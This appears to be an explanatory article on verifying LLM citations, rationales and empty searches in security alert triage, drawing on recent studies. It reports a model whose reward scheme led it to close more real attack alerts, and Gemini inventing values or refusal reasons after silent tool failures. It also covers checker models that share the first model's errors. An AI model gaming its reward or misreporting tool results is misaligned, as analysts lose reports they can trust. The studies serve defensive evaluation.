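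The share of hallucinated rules was 2.81% without the exploit material and 12.91% with it. Most of these rules had a wrong address. The researchers suggest three reasons for the increase:

- The input became much longer, growing on average from about 7,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to more than 58,000 for each rule.
- Some exploits contain example addresses, which a model may copy into a rule without adapting them to the network.
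- The extra detail encourages a model to write more specific rules, and it may fill the specific fields badly.

They also suspect that some models reproduced addresses from rules they had seen in training. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because adding an exploit changes both the length of the input and its content. Copying an example address is similar to citing a record from the wrong host, since in both cases the value exists but belongs somewhere else.

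The exploit material also raised the average share of rules with valid syntax from 67% to 75%. A team that monitored only the automatic syntax check would therefore have seen an improvement, even though more rules contained false details.

Triage systems add similar material when they look up threat intelligence. A report on an earlier attack contains that attack's addresses, file names and times. If a system places the report next to the logs from FIN-BK-02, the model has two sets of plausible values to copy from.

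### Citing from a short list

A more recent study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), gave models fewer opportunities to invent citations and found no invented ones. It uses a simulated organisation modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure, with 200 employees, 343 managed devices, and services running on 166 machines in two computing clusters. The organisation's 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. The simulator adds attacks of 26 types, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and software launches, and records which events belong to which attack.

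Detection software combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into alerts. For each alert, the model receives up to 25 of the events behind it and background from tables of people, devices and services. It returns a verdict, its confidence and the identifiers of the events it relies on. The study tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4.

No answer cited an event absent from the evidence. One pass of the triage stage covered 169 alerts, and zero errors in 169 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%. A SOC that handles thousands of alerts a day could therefore see an occasional invented citation even with a model that performs as well as these did. Even so, these results differ greatly from those of the older studies.

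Because of the answer format, this result covers only whether identifiers match events. A written rationale also contains times, accounts and causes, and the study's check could not detect a misquoted start time or a false statement that one event had caused another.

When an alert came from a real attack, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to that attack. The other 32% to 44% were genuine events from around the same time, so citing them was valid even though they were not part of the attack. Some may have been useful background, such as events showing the account owner's normal working hours, so this share is not an error rate.

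*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) uses the same approach with coarser citations. The system retrieved seven text chunks from stored analysis results and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which internal machine was probably infected. The model named the right address and listed the four supporting files in a separate field. A short list of retrieved sources makes an invented source unlikely and easy to detect. But each file can contain many records, so a reader checking one statement still has to find the relevant record.

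### Why the rates differ

The table sets the four measurements side by side.

| Study | Task | Models | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Summarise a whole ticket | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Comparison in which an analyst found an inaccuracy | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Extract indicators from articles | GPT-4o, o3-mini and two further-trained models | Reported indicator that did not match the experts' list | 12% to 31% |
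| Di Filippo and colleagues | Write detection rules | Openly available models | Rule with an address or vulnerability from outside the context | 2.8%, or 12.9% with exploits |
| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | Cite events by identifier | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 | Answer that cites an absent event | 0% |

The reported rates differ partly because the studies use different definitions. An analyst reading a summary can flag misleading emphasis that a program comparing identifiers would miss. The simulated study would probably have reported a higher rate if its models had written summaries and Google's analysts had graded them.

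The answer format also affects fabrication. In free text, a model can write anything about an incident, including made-up efforts to fix it. If it has to choose identifiers from a list of 25, its input contains all the correct strings and it can write little else. A short input also helps because it contains fewer values to confuse. The increase in hallucinated rules when the researchers supplied exploits is consistent with this, although the exploits' content may have mattered more than their length.

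Newer models are probably better at copying, but these studies don't establish how much of the difference that explains, because the newest models also had the shortest input and the most restricted answers. A fair test would ask an old and a new model to cite from the same short list and then to summarise the same long ticket. Until someone runs that test, a SOC that moves a current model from identifiers to free-text reports should not assume that the zero fabrication rate will carry over.

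Restricting the answer to a list of events makes fabrication less likely, but it also makes the SOC depend more on whatever selected the events. If the remote login at 02:09 is not among the 25 events listed, the model can't cite it.

### Genuine records, wrong conclusions

In the simulated study, the models misjudged many alerts even though every citation was valid. Of the 59 scored alerts that contained at least one event from an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 as benign and flash-lite closed 31, although both had that evidence in their input. Some of these alerts may have been hard for anyone, because one event is not always enough to identify an attack. But the errors arose in choosing among genuine records or in interpreting them.

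Models kept alerts for more attacks when they had more evidence. Without the background tables on people and devices, the share of all attacks that still had an alert in the queue after flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%. Letting a model search for further evidence with tools raised the share from 30% to 47%, but it also raised the number of false alarms left in the queue from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

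Tsegai and colleagues found that agents could have retrieved much of the evidence they missed. They gave five agent designs the same model, GPT-4.1, the same search tools and the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The best design escalated 60% of the attack alerts, but 88% were escalated by at least one of the five. Most of the attack alerts that the best design missed were therefore detectable with the same tools, and the outcome depended on how the agent organised its investigation.

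The study also isolates errors of interpretation. One agent design reviews its own verdict before finishing. This review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 but making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, the agent retrieved no new records between the two verdicts, so it drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Checking that the records were genuine would not have shown which of those conclusions to trust.

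Misreadings can also make harmless activity look like an attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on operating-system logs from 51 attack and benign scenarios. About half came from the researchers' own lab and the rest from a public dataset produced for DARPA, the US military's research agency. On the DARPA data, the models flagged 8% to 80% of the harmless log segments as malicious.

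The researchers checked the models' stated reasons against the logs for 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. The reasons relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks in 18 of the 19, and on the order of events in 17. One harmless scheduled task was named "clear_logs" and ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". The task and the file both existed, but GPT-5 took them as a sign that someone was deleting security records. In four of the 19, a cautious SOC might have wanted to investigate the activity anyway, such as a change that disabled integrity checks, so the dataset's benign label may be debatable in those cases.

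The name svc-backup can mislead a model in the opposite direction on FIN-BK-02. In both cases the model quotes the name correctly and gives it too much weight.

The format of the logs also affects these misreadings. Anand and colleagues gave the models some scenarios both as raw logs and in a compact form that lists which process acted on which object. Only one of the models' 75 false alarms on these scenarios occurred with both formats. Both formats described the same events, so most of the errors depended on the format.

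When the models correctly found an attack, their explanations were fairly good, with average scores for the four tasks ranging from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models under test, graded each explanation against a description of what the simulated attacker had done. Two researchers also rated 30 of the explanations, and Gemini's scores were within a point of their consensus on 93% of them. But these scores cover only correct detections. A reader with a new alert doesn't know whether the detection is correct, and an explanation of a false alarm can quote the logs just as accurately.

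The detection-rule study found a similar gap even after Di Filippo and colleagues filtered out hallucinated rules. Ten experts reviewed a selection of the remaining rules and judged only 37.5% of them correct and fit to deploy. They objected mainly that the rules were too general and would raise false alerts, and they also found faulty logic. Such a rule can describe the attack badly even if every address in it is right.

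Rewarding a model for good citations doesn't solve the problem either. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, first learned from labelled alerts and then practised with a reward for each answer:

reward = points for the verdict − share of cited events that do not exist + ½ × share of cited events that belong to the attack

The second and third terms reward what a reader wants from a citation. The study tested the model on 83 attack alerts of types it had not seen in training. Before training with rewards, the model wrongly closed 36% of them. That share rose in all six training runs, to between 43% and 86%.

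The way verdicts were scored probably explains this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if the alert was harmless and lost 1 point if it was an attack. Sending it to an analyst earned nothing if it was harmless and half a point if it was an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average and sending it on scores p/2, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. A model that followed this incentive would close an alert with a 35% chance of being an attack, and it could do so while citing only genuine events.

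## Checking citations against the logs

A SOC can catch many false citations before anyone reads the rationale. The table lists five checks, from easiest to hardest, and gives an error each would catch in a variant of the FIN-BK-02 alert.

| Check | What it compares | Error it catches | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The cited identifier with the stored records | E4, which does not exist | Code |
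| Value | The quoted value with the stored field | A start time of 02:14 instead of 04:12 | Code |
| Scope | The record's host, account and time with the alert's | A task from FIN-BK-01 | Code |
| Support | The record with the sentence that cites it | The claim that the task started the process | Judgement, often by a second model |
| Omission | The cited records with everything else in the logs | The missing remote login at 02:09 | New searches and judgement |

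Ordinary code can check existence, value and scope because it only has to compare the rationale with stored data. It returns the same answer every time, and anyone who doubts it can look at the two values. Checking whether a record supports a sentence is harder, because that depends on what the sentence means and how the logged systems behave. Omissions are harder still to find, because the missing record could be anywhere in the SIEM and somebody has to decide what counts as contrary evidence.

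*HALLMARK* (2026) similarly ranks false scholarly references by how much effort a person needs to expose them. One lookup is enough to expose an invented document identifier, but a person has to compare several fields to notice that a genuine identifier belongs to a different paper.

None of the five checks reliably catches false information that an intruder wrote into a log field, because the cited record exists and the quotation matches it exactly.

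### Checks that code can run

An existence check should search the model's input as well as the SIEM, because an identifier the model made up could match a real record that the model never read. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a verifier that confirms each cited identifier was in the evidence given to the model and that stated totals match that evidence. If a check fails, the software sends the model a specific error message, such as one naming the record that conflicts with a total, and the model writes a corrected version.

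A value check needs claims that code can read, such as "E2, start time, 02:14". The code may also have to convert formats, since two systems can record the same moment in different time zones. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for AI memory, uses this kind of check to produce fictional case files. A model turns structured entries into prose, then software checks the times, names and evidence identifiers against the originals and regenerates any entry that fails.

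Scope checks need more preparation because the same machine can have different names or addresses in different logs. When Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran simulated attacks for *SecLog-Bench*, they had to record address aliases so that they could match network traffic to host activity. Useful evidence can also lie outside the alert's scope. For example, the record of who last changed the backup script on FIN-BK-02 might be weeks old and come from another account. The model should therefore have to justify a citation that fails the scope check, but a citation should be removed if it fails the existence check.

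### Whether the record supports the sentence

Wang and colleagues give the example of a web server log that contains a request to print the system's password file and the code for a successful reply. The log shows that the request arrived and the server answered, but not that the command ran. To establish that the attack worked, an investigator also needs the host's record of the command and a network reply containing the file's contents.

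Models often miss this distinction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly concluded that one attack had reached the execution stage, but it treated new processes as direct evidence that the attacker's commands had run. No such commands were visible. *LODESTONE* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in a ransomware case. The log records that a program wrote to a file called Address.txt, but it can't show that the program wrote a Bitcoin address there, because it doesn't store file contents.

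Code can handle some support checks if the SOC records what each log source can observe. In *Beyond Collection* (2026), a model credited Zeek, a network monitor, with complete coverage of program execution on the host. The correct figure was 0%, because Zeek monitors only network traffic. Code would catch this mistake without a second model by consulting a table of the events each source can record. Code can also check an ATT&CK number against its name in the catalogue, but it cannot decide whether the technique fits the behaviour.

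Wang and colleagues measured how often the reasoning behind correct answers fails. They gave eight models 216 log excerpts from 29 simulated attack scenarios. The models had to decide how far the attack had progressed, or say that the evidence was insufficient, and cite evidence for every claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate, at 44%, but only 42% of its correct answers came with reasoning that met the benchmark's standard. GPT-5.4 was right on 33% of the excerpts, and its reasoning met the standard in 82% of those cases.

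Another of their experiments shows why a low rate of invalid references is only a weak sign that answers use the evidence correctly. GPT-5.4 received the same evidence from 96 excerpts, once as a flat list and once with related events grouped together. Grouping cut the share of answers with a serious evidence error from 40% to 17%, but the share with an invalid reference only fell from 5% to 4%. A SOC that checked only whether references were valid would have missed most of this improvement, and would also miss a similar decline.

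### Existence, relevance and coverage

Three measures describe a list of citations in a test where the researchers know which events belong to the attack:

- existence = cited identifiers that exist ÷ all cited identifiers
- relevance = cited events that belong to the attack ÷ cited identifiers that exist
- coverage = cited events that belong to the attack ÷ all attack events in the model's input

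Suppose a model receives 25 events, 6 of which belong to the attack, and cites four identifiers. Three of them exist, and two of those belong to the attack. Existence is 3 of 4 (75%), relevance is 2 of 3 (67%), and coverage is 2 of 6 (33%). The table compares this answer with two others.

| What the model cites | Existence | Relevance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attack events, one harmless event and one invented identifier | 75% | 67% | 33% |
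| One attack event | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| All 25 events | 100% | 24% | 100% |

A model can get perfect relevance by citing one obvious event, or perfect coverage by citing everything, so a SOC needs both figures. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, every cited event existed in the logs, but relevance was 56% to 68%.

On a live alert, a SOC can calculate only existence, because nobody yet knows which events belong to an attack. Relevance and coverage also don't work for harmless alerts, which contain no attack events to cite. To test the evidence cited when a model correctly closes an alert, researchers would have to label the records that show the activity was harmless, such as a matching file hash.

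Huang and colleagues measured coverage of facts rather than events. Their system links logged events to sentences in published threat reports, so a reader can check both what happened and why it is suspicious. They tested it on 27 attacks that they reproduced amid ordinary activity, and experts confirmed a reference account of each attack. The system's reports recovered 70% of the facts in those accounts, compared with 52% when the same report generator received the text of the relevant articles without links to individual events. A reader who checked every citation in the system's reports would still have missed the 30% of facts that they left out.

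### Reports from structured evidence in DeepFaith

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, build a citation-style check into the writing of incident reports. DeepFaith takes its evidence from two of their earlier systems. One turns host and network logs into a provenance graph, estimates the stage of the attack and chooses a response, such as disconnecting a machine. The other selects the part of the graph, the times and the reasons that best explain that choice. DeepFaith then works in four steps:

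1. Software converts the evidence into text fields for the attack stage, the times, the events and the response. A link in the graph becomes a short statement, such as one that a process read a file.
2. The software puts these fields into a prompt that forbids unsupported claims. It adds the probability of the estimated stage so that the model can word uncertain findings cautiously.
3. The language model Llama-2-13B writes a summary, a timeline and a reason for the response, in at most 256 tokens.
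4. A verification module splits the report into single claims and compares each with the evidence. If too few claims match, the model writes the report again.

The score is the share of claims that match:

F = (1 / number of claims) × Σ 1[claim matches a fact in the evidence]

The term in square brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Phan and colleagues call F "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with the supplied evidence, not whether the report identifies what caused the decision.

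A report passes if it scores 0.8 or above. In the paper's example, an attacker steals passwords on a workstation and uses them to reach a database server. The report on this attack scores 0.83, the same as a report with one unsupported claim in six. All claims have equal weight, so the model could invent a matching file hash in a ten-claim rationale for FIN-BK-02 and still score 0.9. A SOC that closes alerts automatically should reject any rationale whose verdict depends on an unsupported claim, regardless of the average score.

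Phan and colleagues compared DeepFaith with three alternatives: fixed templates, the same model without the structured fields, and that model with an instruction to reason before writing. They analysed errors in 200 reports.

| Method | Claims that match the evidence | Error rate for invented events | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 72% | 5.2% | 120 |
| Model without structured fields | 68% | 21.4% | 180 |
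| Model that reasons first | 75% | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% | 130 |

The share of events whose time appears in the evidence also rose, from 60% for the model without structured fields to 88%. But any time on the list counts, so an event paired with another event's time can still be scored as correct.

Only 72% of the templates' claims counted as supported, which is puzzling because a template copies its content from the evidence, so nearly all its claims should match. Templates also had the lowest rate of invented events. The paper defines a match but doesn't explain how the software detects one when the wording differs, so part of DeepFaith's 20-point lead over templates may come from the matching method. The researchers also graded finished reports with the same score that DeepFaith uses to reject drafts, which favours their system.

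Rejecting drafts accounts for only part of the improvement. Without that step, 86% of claims still matched, compared with 68% for the model without structured fields. Much smaller models also did well with the full system, and one with 4 billion parameters reached 89%. Clean, structured input seems to matter more than the final check or the size of the model.

However, this evidence is the output of other models, not the logs. If the stage estimate is wrong, a report that repeats it will still match the evidence. To check such a report against the logs, a SOC would also have to trace each field back to the log records it was derived from.

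### Retrieval with selective citation

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, from March 2026, describes a system that asks the model to cite the log summaries behind each answer. Fixed queries produce these summaries by condensing thousands of log events into short facts, such as which accounts logged in from each address. For each question, the system retrieves the seven summaries closest to it in meaning and labels each with a file name. The prompt tells the model to list the files that materially supported its answer, to leave out any it read but did not use, and not to invent file names.

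A selective list of citations shows an analyst where to start and can expose a missing step. In one malware case, intrusion alerts identify the infected machine's address, login records connect that address to a user, and web logs show the download. If an answer names the user but cites only the alerts, the analyst can see that it cites no evidence connecting the address to the user.

The researchers tested eight models on 129 questions about 17 malware cases. Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the reference answers on average, DeepSeek V3 found 89%, and four GPT models found 64% to 69%. On questions with several correct items, Claude cited at least two summaries in 95% of its answers, compared with 31% to 38% for the GPT models. The models that combined more sources also found more of the answers. But the citation figures only count the files each model listed and don't show whether each file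 supported the answer.

An answer could cite genuine files and still contain errors. When asked for the address of the attacker's control server in one case, DeepSeek cited two files and gave the one correct address. GPT-5.2 also cited genuine files but listed five addresses, two of which belonged to Microsoft services. A security-specialised model from Cisco sometimes omitted the list of files, so its citations could not always be checked automatically.

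The instruction to cite only supporting files also has a drawback, because it excludes summaries that contradict the answer, even if the model read them. A SOC could ask for a second list, of records that count against the verdict. For FIN-BK-02, the remote login at 02:09 would belong there if the model had received it. An empty second list would at least be a definite claim, which another model or an analyst could test.

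### Explaining packets from protocol specifications

A model can quote a network packet exactly and still misinterpret it, because the protocol determines what each value means. *PAIEL*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, gives an example from BACnet, a protocol for controlling building equipment. A packet carried a request for a device to write the value 12 to a file. A model without the specification reported that the data was 12 bytes long. This claim would pass a value check because 12 appears in the packet, but it would fail a support check because 12 is the value to be written, not the length of the data.

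The system looks up the packet's operation code in a database that people compiled from the protocol's specification. It also retrieves and condenses related passages from the specification, then gives everything to the model with the packet. With this information, the model identified 12 as the content to be written.

The average gains were small. With GPT-4o as the judge, the explanations scored 0.876 out of 1 for support on BACnet, compared with 0.844 when the model was given only retrieved passages. On DNP3, a protocol for power systems, the scores were 0.695 and 0.675. One of the researchers also rated the accuracy of explanations for 19 packet captures with real alerts. The full system scored 4.84 out of 5 and the model without any specification scored 4.86, so the misreading of "12" may not be typical.

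Seven analysts generally preferred the system's explanations, but they rated it slightly lower than the plain model for telling normal from abnormal traffic (3.29 versus 3.43 out of 5). The evidence limits this task as much as the system does, because a specification shows that a packet is a request for a device to write to a file, but not whether an engineer or an intruder sent it.

### Whether a second model repeats the first one's errors

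Analysts can't read every record behind every sentence, so SOCs often have to use a second model to check whether the cited records support what the first model wrote. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first, because models are trained on similar data. For example, both may treat the name "svc-backup" as proof of a backup.

Using a second model to check the first can lose much of its benefit if both make the same errors. Suppose the first model writes 100 unsupported sentences and the checker normally catches 80% of such sentences. If it is equally likely to catch each one, 20 remain. But if 50 come from a misreading that both models share, the checker accepts all 50 and misses 10 of the others, leaving 60.

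There is evidence that models share errors. Anand and colleagues found 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models raised on the same logs. Huang and colleagues used a model to grade their reports and compared its labels with those of two other models and three human authors. The grader agreed with the other models on 96% and 92% of labels, and with the people on 90%, 90% and 82%. If two graders are each correct on 90% of yes-or-no labels and err independently, they agree only 82% of the time. The higher agreement between models suggests that some of their errors coincide, though people may also have mislabelled some cases.

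Model checkers can still agree closely with people. In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers by checking each claim. The researchers combined the results with fixed rules and sent large disagreements to people. The final decisions matched separate human judgements on 89% of 352 answers. GPT-5.4 received the best reasoning score, but GPT-5.4-mini belongs to the same model family, so a shared weakness could still have raised that score.

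Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often made their verdicts worse when they reviewed their own reasoning, whereas a separate judge in AIDA corrected errors without reversing any correct decision. A support checker should therefore receive the sentence and the records it cites, but not the argument that led the first model to its verdict.

Checking a verdict against separate evidence can be a more independent test than asking a different model. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested investigations in which one of four detection tools gave corrupted results. The models' accuracy fell sharply, but testing the tools' results against evidence that the tools could not influence recovered most of the loss. Errors in that evidence can make the check wrong, so a SOC has to measure the evidence's reliability as well. On FIN-BK-02, checking the file's hash is a better test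 of the backup explanation than asking another model to reread the task and the ticket.

### Records that never reached the model

Checking the citations would not have caught one failure in the March 2026 retrieval study. A query kept only the ten most frequent values in a field, and one attack used at least eleven control addresses. The eleventh never reached the models, so they could not report it or cite the records that contained it. The researchers knew to look for the problem because they had a reference answer, and they fixed it by raising the limit.

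Coverage has the same limitation because it counts only attack events in the model's input. In the earlier example, the model cited two of the six attack events it received. If the attack had left 30 events in the SIEM, the model would have cited only about 7% of them, and citing all six it received would have raised that to only 20%.

For FIN-BK-02, a SOC can confirm that E1, E2 and E3 exist, contain the quoted values, belong to the right server and support every sentence in the rationale. But the list of citations would be the same whether the system searched for remote logins before 02:14 and found none, or never searched for them.

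## Linked queries and searches that find nothing

A linked query would show whether the system ever searched for remote logins to FIN-BK-02. The query's time period and conditions also help a reader notice what the model didn't search for.

Suppose the rationale for FIN-BK-02 includes the claim that there was no other traffic to the outside address, but the linked query covers only this server within an hour of 02:14. The search would have missed another server contacting the same address, or a connection from FIN-BK-02 a week earlier. Someone reading only the rationale would probably assume the search had covered both.

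Tsegai and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a simulated attack. The attacker was guessing page addresses on a website to see which existed, and one guess set off an alert. The triage system searched for that exact address, which the attacker had tried only once, so it found only the original alert and closed it. A search for the sender would probably have revealed the other guesses, and an analyst who saw the query could have suggested that search.

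Google's agent shows the purpose of each search beside the query, so a reader can check whether they match. Google Cloud also documents a button that repeats the whole investigation. Repeating the investigation is a different test, because the agent may choose other searches the second time.

### When a rerun misleads

Rerunning an old query searches the data in the store today, so the result can differ from the original even if the model reported the original correctly.

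The logs behind a linked query may have expired by the time someone reruns it. The search tool in Microsoft's Defender covers up to 30 days of raw data. An auditor who reruns a query after three months may get nothing where the model found 40 records, and might conclude that the model invented them. If the original search found nothing, a rerun after the logs expire will also find nothing, whatever they once contained, and will seem to confirm the result.

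Records can also arrive late. An administrator can extend the five-minute wait of Google's triage agent to at most 20 minutes. According to Google's *Understand rule detection delays*, its detection rules run again about four hours later, and optionally after 30 hours, to pick up late records. An analyst who reruns a triage query the next day may therefore find a login that the agent seems to have ignored, when in fact the record arrived after the agent's search.

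Permissions also affect what a query returns. An analyst without access to the finance servers' logs may get no rows from a query that returned several to the model. If the model had less access than the analyst, its search may have found nothing because it lacked permission to read the records.

Sometimes a linked query finds nothing because of how it is written. A query for "the last seven days" covers a different period each time it runs. Microsoft warns that some ways of aggregating data in Sentinel, its SIEM, can give different results between runs. Sentinel saves the results with the alert unless they are too large.

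Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, recommend a way to make queries on changing research databases repeatable. The database keeps old versions of its data and stores each query with the time it ran. It also stores a checksum, a short code computed from the results and used to check whether they have changed. A reader can then rerun the query on the data both as it was then and as it is now.

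A SOC can approximate the data available to the original search by recording when each log entry arrived and excluding later arrivals from the rerun. If the model's result matches this restricted rerun but not an unrestricted one, the model reported correctly and the new records are a reason to reopen the alert. The SOC also needs to save a copy of the results in its evidence trail, because a checksum can't restore the logs once they expire.

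### How much an empty result is worth

The value of an empty result depends on how often the search would have found something during an attack. Suppose a detection rule produces 1,000 alerts and 50 of them come from attacks. For each alert, the model runs a search that finds traces of 60% of attacks and returns nothing for 98% of harmless alerts.

| | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Chance of attack |
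|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Search finds something | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Search finds nothing | 20 | 931 | 2.1% |
| Malformed search finds nothing | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for an empty search:

P(attack | nothing found) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.020 / 0.951 ≈ 2.1%

The 0.40 is the share of attacks that the search misses. A malformed search returns nothing whether or not there was an attack, so both 0.40 and 0.98 become 1 and the chance of an attack stays at 5%. If a reader puts the chance of a malformed search at 20%, an empty result lowers the chance of an attack only to 2.7%.

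Whether 2.1% is low enough to close the alert depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false dismissal does a SOC 100 times as much harm as a needless escalation, the SOC should close an alert only when the chance of attack is below about 1%, and escalate it otherwise. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify escalating an alert but not closing it.

Another search with the same success rates could bring the risk below this threshold, leaving 8 attacks among about 920 alerts, or 0.9%. This assumes that the two searches miss different attacks. If both read the same incomplete log, the extra search adds almost nothing.

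### Searches that fail without an error

In the FIN-BK-02 case, suppose the model's query searches for the outside address as the source of the traffic. The server opened the connection, so the network log lists that address as the destination. The search runs without an error but finds nothing, no matter how often the server contacted the address.

The download at 02:14 was traffic to that address, so this search should return at least that connection if it covers 02:14 and the query doesn't exclude it. If it returns nothing, either the query is wrong or the log doesn't cover the server. A SOC can test other searches the same way, by running them on activity it knows took place.

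Models often write faulty queries. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), nearly all the SIEM queries from models without special support needed manual changes before they would run. With a method that restricted the syntax and supplied relevant examples, 88% ran unchanged.

A query that runs may still search for the wrong thing. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, tested models on 230 requests for searches in Microsoft's query language. Without help, GPT-4o wrote valid syntax for 97% of them, but only 27% of its queries were valid for the database's tables and columns. In the researchers' best system, a small model drafts the query and another model corrects it using a list of real columns. This raised the 27% figure to 91%.

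However, the columns these queries filtered on overlapped with those in the reference queries by only 54% on average. An extra harmless filter also lowers this score, so it isn't an error rate. But Muzammil and colleagues include an example in which the corrected query reads the right table and filters on the wrong column. They point out that such a mistake can make a query silently return no rows and let a real threat go undetected.

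Models handle failures much better when the tool reports them. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash request a value from a tool that never supplied a usable one. They counted how often the model gave a value anyway, treated missing data as zero or "none", or invented a reason for refusing to answer. Under their main prompt, the model did none of these when the tool returned an error. It did one of them in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success but permissions had blanked out the value, and in 8.1% of cases when the result was empty.

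Adding an instruction to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The instruction counts every empty result as a failed retrieval, but a search of the logs may correctly find nothing, so a SOC would need to adapt it. It also can't reveal that a search used the wrong column. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes that a search tool cannot detect its own failure.

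### What five kinds of agent did with empty searches

Tsegai and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of five agent designs also shows what agents do with search results. Some other tests leave this out. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, for example, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) give agents the evidence files for each case, so the agents don't have to decide what to look for in the wider logs.

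Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent starts with only an alert. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company, including an attack, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. For each alert, the agent could search the store for related alerts and for accounts or addresses, count events, and look for unusual patterns. It then had to escalate or close the alert.

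The five designs, all using GPT-4.1, organise the investigation differently:

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- **ReAct** uses each result to choose the next search, up to five.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- **Chain-of-Verification** writes and answers checking questions before it revises its verdict.

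Direct-Prompt used the least text and did best, but it still closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text and closed 158.

The agents were far more likely to close an attack alert when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it retrieved no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned some. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. On harmless alerts, finding records changed the closure rate by no more than 2.8 percentage points for any agent. Across all five agents, 211 of the 602 false dismissals came from investigations that retrieved no records.

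The empty searches gave the agents no good reason to close these alerts. When agents closed an alert without finding any records, they were right 937 times and wrong 211 times, so 18.4% of these alerts were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. As a group, these searches were no more informative than the malformed search in the Bayes example, although the SIEM had accepted them as valid.

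An agent that closes every alert after finding nothing can look reliable, because it is right about four times out of five on this sample. If the sample contained fewer attacks, the agent would be right even more often, but its searches would be no more informative.

ReAct searched more than Direct-Prompt but did worse overall. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not have caused this drop, because harder alerts may produce more of them. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both methods found records, they performed similarly, with ReAct escalating 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain its worse overall result.

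Self-Refine's review made 79 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 16 wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification's review made 132 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 25. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attack alerts that Chain-of-Verification escalated fell from 121 to 67.

### How AIDA separates the roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to correct these habits. It divides the investigation among three roles played by a language model and one by ordinary software. All four share a ledger and can add entries to it but can't change earlier ones.

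1. The Strategist, a model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches in a round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search. It records whether the search found records, ran but matched nothing, or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict, cites the ledger entries that support it and states its confidence. If it has used all its searches, it has to propose a verdict from what it has.
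4. The Adversary, a separate run of the model, receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal, or for missing evidence that could change it.
5. The Judge, another separate run, gives the final verdict or specifies what to look for in another round. After three rounds it has to decide.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity before it escalates an alert, and evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation before it closes one. Its instructions state that finding no supporting threat events in the searches is not enough by itself to close an alert.

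In one example, an account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed escalation with a confidence of 0.95 because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary replied that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

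This argument also relies on the absence of records, so a reader should check the query behind it. The alert came from a rule that fires only on successful logins. If the Strategist had searched only for other alerts from that rule, the results could not have included a failed login.

### Results and costs

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated about 12 harmless ones. Direct-Prompt missed 91 attack alerts. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for Direct-Prompt. At 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $900 more per day.

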